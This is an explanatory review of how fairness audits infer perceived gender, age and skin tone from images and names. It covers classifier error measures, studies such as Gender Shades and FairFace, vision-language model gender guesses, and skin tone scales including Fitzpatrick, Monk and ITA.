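# Inferring Perceived Age, Gender Expression and Skin Tone from Data: Methods, Errors and Effects on Audits

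## What an inferred label stands for and why it is used

Demographic inference is the use of a model to sort people into social categories, such as age groups, genders or bands of skin tone, when the data do not state them. Researchers and companies often use it in audits to find out who appears in a dataset, or whether an AI system works worse for some groups than for others. In a typical case, an auditor has 10,000 photographs from the web and wants to know how many of the people in them are women or are over 60. The files carry no names or birth dates, and the people in them never filled in a form giving their gender or age. An attribute classifier is a model that takes an image, a name or another record and returns a category. The auditor can use one to label every photograph by the evening, but it is much less obvious what those labels describe.

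### Why the information is missing

Usually nobody collected self-reported demographic data. Whoever gathered a dataset's photographs had no contact with the people in them, and *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) points out that nobody can go back and ask those people how they see themselves. Companies know slightly more about their own users. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, and almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Their companies generally had data on age and gender. Few had data on race outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, partly because privacy law made legal teams cautious. Outside auditors often had to give advice without seeing any of the data.

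Cost is another reason to infer labels, though it matters much more for web-scale datasets than for a set of 10,000 photographs. For *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), crowdworkers labelled faces at 1.2 cents per judgement, with five judgements for each attribute of each image. At that price, labelling gender, age and skin tone in 10,000 photographs would take 150,000 judgements and cost $1,800. The same work on 400 million images, roughly the size of the web dataset LAION-400M, would cost $72 million. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) accordingly relies on automatic labels.

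The $1,800 would buy only strangers' impressions. Getting people's own answers means recruiting them and taking or licensing new pictures. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) did this for 10,318 images in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. They paid data vendors nearly $308,500 and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total was about $74 for each image they kept, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it.

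A face from an image generator belongs to nobody, so it has no age, gender or ethnicity of its own for researchers to find out, whatever their budget. People will still perceive these traits in it, just as museum visitors see the *Venus de Milo* as a woman although it is a block of marble.

### Three answers for one person

Suppose one of the 10,000 photographs shows Robin, who is 43 and non-binary and has short hair and a dark jacket in the picture. On a form, Robin would write "non-binary" and "43". These answers are Robin's self-reported identity, the category a person gives for themselves. (Age is more a fact than an identity, but audits treat it the same way.) Five annotators who see only the photograph mostly answer "man" and "thirties". Their answers are the perceived label, the category an observer assigns from appearance. The inferred label is the output of the auditor's classifier,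 which returns "woman" and "40 to 49".

The classifier's gender label for Robin is wrong, since it disagrees with both Robin and the annotators. Its age label agrees with Robin but not with the annotators, so it is right only if the auditor wants to know how old Robin is rather than how old Robin looks. The auditor has to decide which of the two the label is meant to capture, because better engineering can't settle that.

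Face classifiers often learn from annotators' answers, in which case their output only predicts how an observer would describe the face. *Towards causal benchmarking* defines the "age" or "gender" of a face as "the algorithm's prediction of a casual observer's report of their perception" of what the face outwardly displays. Errors can enter at the prediction, the report or the perception. Observers also disagree with each other. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), which added demographic labels to the image collection ImageNet, workers kept labelling each picture until they reached a consensus. This procedure produces one answer per picture and hides how much the workers disagreed.

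### Which answer suits which question

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) matches measures of race to research topics, using a scheme adapted from the sociologist Wendy Roth. The box a person ticks on a form suits population statistics and rates of disease, while an open question about identity suits research on voting and political attitudes. The race strangers perceive at first glance suits the study of racial profiling, because a security guard who follows a customer around a shop acts on the customer's looks without knowing how the customer identifies. The race people infer from an accent or a surname suits the study of discrimination in housing and at work.

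These measures can assign different races to the same person, and changing the measure changes what a statistic counts even when its name stays the same. For example, the US census kept the label "race" in its tables when it moved in 1960 from having interviewers record people's race to having people state it themselves.

The auditor's photographs raise questions of both sorts. If the worry is that pictures of doctors will teach viewers (or a model) to expect men, perceived labels are the right target, because viewers never see self-reports. To count the women in the dataset, the auditor needs self-reports, and the classifier's output is at best a substitute. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of computational linguistics papers that needed both kinds of label. The study used authors' names to examine who writes the papers, which is a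 matter of identity, and who gets cited, which may depend on how readers perceive a name. It used the same label for both questions, although an author's identity and readers' perception of it need not match.

A label for a figure in a generated image can only describe how the figure is perceived, because it has no identity of its own. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote to *Bias at the End of the Score* that they use "female image subject" as shorthand for the perceived identity of a synthetic figure. Readers who skip the footnote could easily think the phrase describes more than perception.

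### Gender expression and skin tone

Two pairs of terms cause most of the confusion, and the first is gender identity and gender expression. The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) defines identity as a core part of a person's sense of self, and expression as how someone signals gender to others through behaviour and appearance. The two may not match, and expression can change from one setting to another. The American Psychological Association's definition adds that people may communicate gender without intending to, and that how others interpret it depends on the culture. All ten experts in one round of *An expert perspective on diversity-oriented standards for assessing sex and gender* approved this definition.

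A photograph records some of a person's gender expression on one day, but not their gender identity. *REVISE* (2020), a tool for measuring bias in image datasets, warns that nobody can infer sex assigned at birth from an image either. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) applied this caution by asking annotators whether a person appeared to have more stereotypically female attributes, more stereotypically male attributes, or attributes outside the binary, and by letting them answer that they could not tell. Perceived gender still depends both on hair and clothes, which people choose, and on jaws and beards, which are partly a matter of sex traits. A label of "woman" doesn't show which of these cues the observer relied on.

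The other pair is skin tone and race. Skin tone is a visible property, which annotators place on a scale such as the ten-step Monk scale or the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Race is a social category shaped by history, law, ancestry and self-understanding. People of one race can span much of a skin tone scale, and people of different races, such as a Tamil and a Nigerian, may share a step on it. Gustafson and colleagues state that skin tone is not a proxy for race. *REVISE* uses it as one because nothing better was available, but calls it a poor one. An audit should make claims only about the attribute it labeled. If it sorted people by skin tone, it can report that a system fails more often on darker skin, but not that it fails more often on Black people.

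### From record to published figure

An audit of this kind begins with a record, such as a photograph, a generated image, a caption or a name. If the record is a picture, a detector finds the people in it. The attribute classifier then gives each person a label probability for every category it uses, say 0.7 for "woman" and 0.3 for "man". A rule converts these probabilities into a hard label, the most likely category, which the auditor treats as certain. The auditor then counts the labels and publishes a share or a difference between groups.

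*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) follows this route for generated faces, automatically estimating the gender, race, age and attractiveness of each one. Some chains are cruder, such as the one *REVISE* uses to derive one set of gender labels from captions alone. An image counts as male if at least one caption contains the word "man" and none mentions "woman".

If 30% of the auditor's 10,000 photographs carry the label "woman", the textbook 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points either way. That margin covers only random sampling error and assumes that every label is correct. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) argue for accounting for label quality in the statistical tests, which requires the auditor to know how often the classifier errs, and on whom.

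### Measuring the errors

To find out, the auditor needs people whose answers are known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the auditor collects self-reports from 40 women and 60 men and runs their photographs through the classifier.

| Self-reported gender | Label "woman" | Label "man" | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 24 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| Men | 3 | 57 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 27 | 63 | 10 | 100 |

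Coverage is the share of cases for which the tool returns a usable label. Here it is 90% overall, but 75% for women and 100% for men.

The confusion matrix gives, for each reference category, the share of cases that receive each label. Among the 30 women with a label, 80% are labeled "woman" and 20% "man". Among the 60 men, 5% are labeled "woman" and 95% "man". Accuracy within each group is the share labeled correctly, 80% for women and 95% for men, and the 15-point difference is a group gap. Overall accuracy is 81 out of 90, or 90%, which hides the gap and excludes the ten women without a label. If the auditor counts those women as failures, accuracy for women drops to 60%.

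The auditor who simply counted labels would report that 27 of 90 people, or 30%, are women. The true share is 40%.

Overall accuracy has another weakness, which is that a lazy tool can score well on it. A classifier that answered "man" every time would be right for 60 of these 90 people, or 67%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement between two labellers, *p*ₒ, with the agreement *p*ₑ that they would reach by chance if each kept its own mix of labels:

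κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here kappa compares the classifier's labels with the self-reports. Observed agreement is 0.90 and chance agreement is (30/90 × 27/90) + (60/90 × 63/90), or about 0.57, which gives a kappa of 0.77. The tool that always outputs "man" has a kappa of 0.

The table has no row for Robin. A tool with only two gender categories will mislabel every non-binary person it labels, and testing it on a dataset without non-binary people won't reveal these errors.

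Hard labels also discard information. Gautam and colleagues give the example of the name Miaoran, which a tool might assign a 60% probability of being female. Hard labels would count ten people called Miaoran as ten women, while adding up the probabilities gives six, which is closer to the truth if the 60% holds for these particular people. Many researchers drop such names instead. Dropping them lowers coverage and changes who is left in the data, because uninformative names are more common in some groups than in others. Many Chinese names, for example, lose their association with gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

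### Reliability and validity

All of these measures depend on the column of labels the auditor trusts. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) draws on social measurement to describe how researchers use a proxy, something observable that they take to be related, to measure what they cannot observe. For example, some health programmes use past spending as a proxy for need when they pick patients for extra care. Spending systematically understates the need of patients with less access to care, who cost less even when they are just as ill. An inferred label is also a proxy, and it can have the same kind of systematic error.

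A label is reliable if the same case gets the same label again, and valid if it captures what the auditor says it does. Many classifiers return the same output for the same file, so a second photograph of the same person in different light is a better test of reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. If a tool's age guesses scatter evenly around the truth, the average age over 10,000 photographs will still be about right, but if it makes everyone over 60 five years too young, adding more photographs won't remove that error.

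A label can be highly reliable and still not be valid for the claim. If all five annotators had called Robin a man, they would have agreed perfectly, but their labels would have been worthless as a record of Robin's identity. Some evaluations of name-based gender tools make this mistake. Gautam and colleagues note that these evaluations take annotators' labels as the truth but present the result as a test of how well the tool finds a person's gender. An accuracy of 95% in such a test means that the tool agrees with the annotators 95% of the time. To find out how often the annotators agree with the people they labelled, somebody would have to ask those people.

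## Gender labels from faces and bodies

Gender is usually the easiest demographic attribute to predict from a photograph. In recent tests, the best face classifiers matched the reference label for about 98% of pictures. But those tests used visible faces and only two categories, and the tools do much worse on pictures where the face isn't visible and on people who don't fit either category.

### From a photograph to a label

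A face classifier starts with a detector, which scans the photograph and draws a box around each face. Software then crops the picture to the box, usually rotates it so the eyes are level, and resizes it to a fixed number of pixels. If the detector misses someone, that person gets no label and is not counted.

A neural network called an encoder then converts the crop into a feature vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but faces that look alike end up with similar lists. A final layer combines the numbers into a score *a* for "woman" and a score *b* for "man", and a formula called softmax turns the scores into label probabilities that add up to 1:

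*p*(woman) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Scores of 2.0 and 1.15, for example, give probabilities of 0.70 for "woman" and 0.30 for "man". The hard label is "woman", as it would be if the probability were 0.99.

Many users never see the probabilities. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, examined ten commercial image analysis services, eight of which classified gender. All eight used two categories, and only five returned a score along with the label. For a picture of a young woman next to a statue, the service Clarifai returned 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male, a near tie that the label alone would not have shown.

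A vision-language model generates a gender label as text in reply to a question, rather than through a final layer reserved for gender. It cuts the picture into patches, converts each patch into a vector, and processes these vectors together with the words of the question. Whoever writes the question therefore sets the categories, and can add "cannot tell" without retraining the model. The model processes the whole picture, so clothes, tools and the room can all affect the reply. It can also label a person photographed from behind, whom a face classifier would skip. Users can ask for a confidence figure, but the model generates that number as text too, and it is not guaranteed to behave like a probability.

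### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known test of gender classifiers, evaluated 2017 versions of products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Two existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (80% and 86%), so a classifier could score well on them while failing on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a Fitzpatrick skin type, and the study counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The reference labels for gender came from names, titles such as "Ms", and appearance, so they record perceived gender.

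The table gives the percentage of each group that received the wrong label.

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

(The paper calls its accuracy figure "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of "woman" labels that are correct. Its numbers only add up as the share of women who got the right label.)

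Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people and at least 61% of each system's errors. Picture quality was one possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where the photographs were more uniform. Microsoft's system mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Picture quality can't explain that, but the result doesn't prove that skin tone itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

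All three companies released new versions within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. Overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, and error for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 points. The largest drop was from around 34.5% to about 4%. The retest used the same benchmark, so it doesn't show how the new versions performed on other pictures. Systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The difference suggests that public criticism pushed the first three companies to improve, although a comparison of five companies is weak evidence.

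Amazon rejected the result. VentureBeat quoted its representative as saying that the test did not represent how a customer would use the product. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, objected that the audit ignored the confidence levels that most such tools return. A customer could discard the low-confidence labels, and the remaining ones would presumably contain fewer errors.

This is a fair point about Amazon and Kairos, whose services returned scores, but customers of Microsoft or Face++ got only a label and so couldn't filter by score. Filtering can also affect groups unequally. In the 2017 test, IBM's scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. An auditor who discarded every label scored below 0.9 would probably make fewer mistakes, but would lose a larger share of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned people,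 so part of the accuracy gap between the groups would become a gap in coverage.

### FairFace and the 2025 benchmark

FairFace, a free classifier that predicts race, gender and age from a face, is now the most widely used off-the-shelf tool for labelling faces in fairness research, according to *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis* (Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2025). Its developers, Kärkkäinen and Joo, built a dataset of about 108,000 faces with roughly equal numbers from each racial group, because a model trained mostly on white faces tends to be less accurate on others. The balanced data made accuracy more even across groups.

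An October 2025 benchmark compares FairFace with DeepFace, an open-source alternative, and with classifiers the researchers built themselves. They started with encoders already trained for face recognition (telling whether two photographs show the same person) and trained only the last stage on demographic labels.

On Balanced Faces in the Wild, a set of 20,000 photographs of 800 people, DeepFace matched the reference gender for 85.4% of pictures, FairFace for 96.3%, and the strongest of the new classifiers that the paper recommends for 97.7%. The new classifier's accuracy also varied least across groups, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 2.0 for FairFace and far more for DeepFace. With the same type of encoder but a last stage that can only draw a straight boundary between the categories, accuracy fell to 95.0%.

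The benchmark's other dataset for gender, BUPT, is a weaker test. It lacked gender labels, so Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues ran FairFace on several photographs of each person and treated the majority label as correct. They checked 500 people and found that more than 99.5% of these labels were right. FairFace scored 98.1% on BUPT and the new classifier 98.6%, though FairFace's results were slightly more even. But FairFace's score partly measures its agreement with itself, and the new classifiers learned gender from the same kind of majority vote.

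The benchmark team also tried to rebuild FairFace from its public data and reached only 92.3% on Balanced Faces in the Wild. FairFace's developers have not released the training code, and they trained the original partly on proprietary data. An auditor can measure FairFace's error rate on a given set of pictures but can't trace the errors to their source.

#### Do several photographs of one person get the same label?

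A useful classifier should not change a person's gender when the lighting changes. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues measure this with entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of labels is. If *p*ₖ is the share of a person's photographs that receive label *k*, and there are *C* categories, the person's score is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ / log *C*

The score is 0 if every photograph gets the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. Suppose a classifier returns "woman" for 7 of a person's 10 photographs and "man" for the other 3. With logarithms to base 2, log *C* is 1, and the score is

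*H* = −(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88

Seven out of ten may sound fairly consistent, but it scores close to an even split. Nine out of ten would still give 0.47.

A tool's overall score is the average across people. The recommended classifier scored 0.12 on Balanced Faces in the Wild, which could mean that about one person in seven had labels split 7 to 3 while everyone else's agreed perfectly. FairFace's published scores on the two datasets are 0.19 and 0.22. These are identical to its scores for ethnicity, so the table may contain a copying error.

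Auditors can use this measure without knowing anyone's gender, as long as they have several photographs of each person. But it can't detect consistent mistakes, so a woman labeled "man" in all ten of her photographs gets a perfect score of 0.

### Vision-language models and ambiguous pictures

When a face is clearly visible, most vision-language models label gender about as accurately as dedicated classifiers. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) gave four models pictures from two versions of Casual Conversations, a collection of videos of paid participants, and asked them to choose between two genders. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n and Qwen 2.5 Omni got between 94% and 99% right on both versions. Phi-4 Multimodal got 95.4% right on one version but 48.8% on the other, which is no better than guessing. A high score on one dataset therefore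 doesn't guarantee a high score on another, even when both contain the same kind of picture.

Real image collections also include people who are wearing helmets, seen from behind or too far away to make out. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four open-weight models on such cases. The researchers generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a person checked each picture and removed any with visible signs of gender.

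When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. The fourth, LLaVA, mentioned one in a minority of cases, nearly always male. The researchers then asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" All four models mostly picked "male", even for many jobs that women usually do.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" replies, range over four models |
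|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

No reply can be right or wrong, because the figures have no visible gender, but the replies would still distort a gender count. Averaged over the 15 occupations, women hold 58% of the jobs in US statistics, but Qwen2-VL, one of the four models, replied "male" for 76% of the pictures. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results, so the pattern was not limited to generated pictures.

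Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured whether the vectors for image patches inside the models lay closer to words such as "mother" or "father". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the vectors leaned towards the female words in the middle layers, but the lean faded or reversed before the output. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the lean towards female words. These results should worry an auditor measuring how often pictures show women in stereotyped ways, because the stereotype may have helped to produce the gender label.

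Letting the model decline to assign a gender is an obvious precaution. The three models that gave gender-neutral descriptions assigned a gender to the same pictures when the prompt required one, so much of the problem comes from requiring an answer. Both studies used small or older models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### What two categories leave out

All of these accuracy figures depend on the assumption that everyone is either a woman or a man. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined whether 58 research papers on gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017, treated gender as binary, as unchangeable, and as something that physical features reveal. According to Vice, more than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% as unchangeable. Among papers that focused on gender, more than 80% treated it as purely physical.

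Keyes argues that this view leaves out transgender people by definition. Non-binary people have no category, and a trans man gets the wrong one if the tool relies on features associated with the sex he was assigned at birth. The view also poorly describes how people judge each other's gender. According to the sociological research Keyes draws on, people rely on posture, dress and voice, then justify their judgement with physical features.

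Scheuerman and colleagues tested how often four commercial services labelled people's gender correctly. They used 2,450 public Instagram photographs, each showing one clear, unfiltered face, with 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had put on their own posts. The table gives the percentage labelled correctly, counting "male" as correct for trans men and "female" for trans women.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
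|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4 | 95.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95.4 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 99.4 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 90.6 | 77.4 | 94.3 | 87.1 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 61.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the two-category design. More accurate classifiers of the same kind would raise the other rows and leave this one unchanged.

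People who post under #transman may differ from trans men in general, for instance if they use the tag more during transition. Some trans men and women also post under #man and #woman, so those rows don't include only cisgender people. But the 27-point gap between #man and #transman is too large to dismiss, and the services were tested under favourable conditions, on clear pictures of single faces.

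It is hard to say which features led to the errors. In a separate test of the services' descriptive image labels, Microsoft's labels for a trans man with long wavy hair, eyeliner and red lipstick included "woman". That fits a tool that relies on gender presentation, but the label "boy" for a trans woman with fuchsia lipstick does not.

FACET's human annotators could choose a third gender category, but they used it for only 95 of about 50,000 people (0.2%). They marked 67% as more stereotypically male and 21% as more stereotypically female, and could not tell for 11%.

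This 0.2% is not an estimate of how many non-binary people are in the pictures, because many of them look to strangers like women or men, as Robin did in the earlier example. A classifier trained on such labels would have very few examples of the third category and would hardly ever return it.

Small numbers also make the group difficult to study. FACET sorts people into 52 occupations and activities, which leaves an average of fewer than two people from this group in each. Gustafson and colleagues report that a model for tracing people's outlines had an average recall of 63 for this group, compared with 72 for people with stereotypically male attributes and 71 for people with stereotypically female attributes. That gap could easily be due to chance, because the score for this group is based on at most 95 people. Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that their categories risk erasing genders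 that don't fit them.

### Presentation and identity

Defenders of these tools can reply that the tools were never meant to detect identity. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says in its developer documentation that its gender predictions describe the physical appearance of a face in one image, and that customers shouldn't use them to determine anyone's gender identity. AWS gives the example of a male actor who wears a long-haired wig and earrings for a role, for whom the tool might predict "female". Clarifai used the same idea in its labels, calling the attribute "gender appearance" and the categories "masculine" and "feminine".

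The reply that these tools predict perceived gender rather than identity works when an audit makes claims about how people appear in pictures, such as whether an image generator draws engineers who look like men. It also changes how to read the results for trans men. Scheuerman and colleagues compared the services' labels with people's own hashtags and did not ask strangers how they perceived the same faces. Strangers may have made some of the same errors, and in those cases the label would be correct for a tool that predicts perception.

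Some errors, though, look like failures to recognise presentation. The women in *Gender Shades* looked like women to the annotators, who also had their names and titles, but the systems labelled up to a third of the darker-skinned women as men. One of the trans men in the Instagram study had a beard, and Microsoft's service labelled him female. Presentation also comes in more than two kinds. A probability of 0.5 might mean that a face looks androgynous, but it might also come from a shadow or a blurred photograph, and it's impossible to tell which from the number alone.

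The reply fails when someone uses the label to count people or to make decisions about them. AWS recommends using its predictions for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of female users compared with male users. That percentage describes who the users are, so it relies on the same claim about identity that AWS warns against on that page. Aggregation removes errors only if they cancel out. In the Instagram study they generally would not have, because Amazon's service labelled 134 of the trans men female but only 33 of the trans women male. The problem is worse for individual decisions. Keyes found proposals to use gender recognition to trigger an alert when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. Whether a trans man could enter without trouble would then depend on a label for his appearance.

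Google was stricter than Amazon. In February 2020 it removed gendered labels from its image labelling service, saying that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*. The service now returns "person" instead. In a university press release reprinted by SciTechDaily, Scheuerman's team recommends labels for visible features such as long hair or make-up, which would keep more detail. An auditor could then report how many doctors in a set of pictures have long hair, but readers would still have to guess how many are women.

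## Skin tone labels from pixels, models and human raters

An auditor can report that a photograph shows light brown skin without making any claim about identity. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of two image generators, adds that several researchers prefer to sort people by skin tone because racial categories differ across societies and studies. But the colour of skin in a photograph depends on the light and the camera as well as the person, and people often choose different shades for the same photograph.

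### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The American dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease. Doctors who went by hair and eye colour had given some patients doses that were too high, so Fitzpatrick asked patients how their skin reacted to the sun. People of type I always burn and never tan. The first version had four types, all for white skin, and Fitzpatrick later added types V and VI for brown and black skin.

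A Fitzpatrick type summarises a history of sunburn and tanning, which a photograph doesn't show. Annotators who assign types to pictures, as the dermatologist did for *Gender Shades*, have to go by visible colour instead. The definitions also fit many people poorly. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which the standard definitions could classify only 42% of an ethnically diverse group.

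The sociologist Ellis Monk designed the ten-step Monk scale to classify visible skin colour, and Google released it in 2022. Monk wanted to cover the range of skin tones across the Americas without giving annotators too many choices; an older scale by Felix von Luschan has 36 shades. Annotators compare a person with ten shaded spheres, and researchers who need exact colours use ten flat swatches.

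*Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024) compared both scales with skin colour measured by a colorimeter, a handheld device that touches the skin and records its colour under its own lamps. The study analysed data from 1,747 volunteers, who also rated their own skin on each scale. The researchers developed a third scale, Colorimetric Skin Tone, deriving its ten evenly spaced shades from 2,517 earlier colorimeter readings.

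| Scale | Steps | Lightness units per step | Variation in answers explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | 6 | 14.7 | 30% |
| Monk | 10 | 7.4 | 57% |
| Colorimetric Skin Tone | 10 | 4.9 | 61% |

The volunteers' skin ranged from about 30 to 70 on a 0-to-100 lightness scale. A difference of almost 15 units moved the average Fitzpatrick answer by only one step, so the Fitzpatrick scale groups together people whose skin looks clearly different. The last column shows the share of variation in answers that a statistical model could explain from measured colour, race and, for the two colour scales, the test conditions.

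The Monk scale did much better, but its lighter swatches were a rather poor match for the measured skin of the people who chose them. Cook and colleagues also point out that nobody has published the method behind its ten colours. Their own scale was more accurate, although they are not neutral judges of it. Volunteers who saw the Monk scale on a white background rather than a grey one rated themselves 0.7 steps lighter, because a white background makes every swatch look darker.

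### Measuring colour from pixels

Auditors who can't afford raters can compute skin tone from the picture. The usual method uses CIELAB, which describes each colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

Software finds the skin pixels in a face, averages their colour and computes the individual typology angle (ITA):

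ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

The factor 180/π converts the result to degrees, and a larger angle means lighter skin. Researchers commonly divide the angles into six bands: very light (above 55°), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°).

Suppose a face has an L* of 65 and a b* of 18. Then (65 − 50) / 18 is 0.83, and the angle is about 40 degrees, in the intermediate band. If someone draws a curtain and cuts the light by about a third, L* falls to 55. With the same b*, the angle is then about 16 degrees, in the tan band. Dimmer light would also lower b* to about 16, but the angle would still be only about 18 degrees.

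The choice of camera can affect measured skin tone more than curtains do. Cook and colleagues had photos of eight people taken on the same day with three devices. The average lightness of the faces differed by about 23 units between the brightest and darkest devices. A drop of that size would move the face in the example from 40 degrees to −24, past the tan band and into brown.

Researchers distinguish apparent skin tone, the colour in the picture, from true skin tone, the colour of the person's skin under neutral light. An auditor needs apparent tone to test whether a face detector fails on dark images, and true tone to test whether it fails on people with dark skin. The individual typology angle (ITA) calculated from an ordinary photograph measures apparent tone.

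*TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) contains 7,299 images with deliberately varied lighting, which six annotators sorted into six classes of true skin tone, from "dark" to "pale". ITA matched their label for 25% of the images, not far above the 17% expected from random guessing. In one picture, strong reflections made a tan face look light, and in another, backlighting made brown skin look dark. ITA should be more accurate on most photographs because their lighting is less dramatic, but auditors of web images can't assume good lighting.

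Matching pixels to the Monk swatches is an unreliable way to label skin tone. Schumann and colleagues tried a published method that averages the skin pixels and picks the nearest swatch. The software meant to find the skin included bits of background and missed parts of faces, particularly dark ones. The researchers then drew boxes around bare skin by hand, but the nearest swatch still often differed from Monk's own label for the person.

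#### Redness and the hue angle

The ITA formula has no a* in it, so it ignores how red the skin is. Take two faces that both have an L* of 65 and a b* of 18, one with an a* of 10 and the other with an a* of 18. Both get an ITA of 40 degrees, although the second is visibly redder. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, propose reporting lightness together with a hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*) × 180/π

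The first face has a hue angle of 61 degrees and the second 45. The study's threshold is 55 degrees, so the first counts as yellow and the second as red. Dimmer light reduces a* and b* by roughly the same proportion, so it hardly changes the hue angle, but a coloured lamp or a camera's colour settings can change it.

Measuring the redness of skin as well as its lightness helps in testing models. Thong and colleagues used an image generator to change the skin colour in 30,000 celebrity portraits, then ran Microsoft's smile detector on them. The detector correctly labelled 81% of the unsmiling faces before the change and 70% after the researchers made the skin redder. An audit that sorted people only from light to dark could have missed this drop. The generator sometimes altered other details, such as the background or the direction of gaze, so redness may not account for the whole drop.

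Hue has much less effect on how people use the existing scales. Among the volunteers in the colorimeter study, the largest difference in hue corresponded to little more than one step on the Monk scale. An auditor who only wants to predict perceived skin tone can mostly rely on lightness if the lighting is known.

### Human raters

Bad lighting affects human ratings much less than it affects pixel averages. In the study by Cook and colleagues, the same face appeared 23 units darker on one device than on another, but ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 units. Raters can see that a whole picture is underexposed and allow for it.

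Human raters can also learn to use the Monk scale much as its inventor does. Schumann and colleagues released 1,515 photographs of 19 people in different poses and lighting, with Monk's label for each person. Five annotators from each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then rated every photograph. The median rating was within one step of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. On average it was 0.78 steps away, across good and bad lighting.

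Skin tone labels differed somewhat by where the raters lived. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India mostly placed one person between steps 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose steps 5 to 7 (Monk had chosen 6). Only three of the 36 comparisons in that test were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. But the larger study with annotators from five countries also found regional differences. When picture quality is poor or unknown, Schumann's team recommends ten raters per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

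*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer vision papers that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling procedure in detail, analysed the raters' uncertainty and reported how many people fell into each category. Eight of the others didn't name the scale they used.

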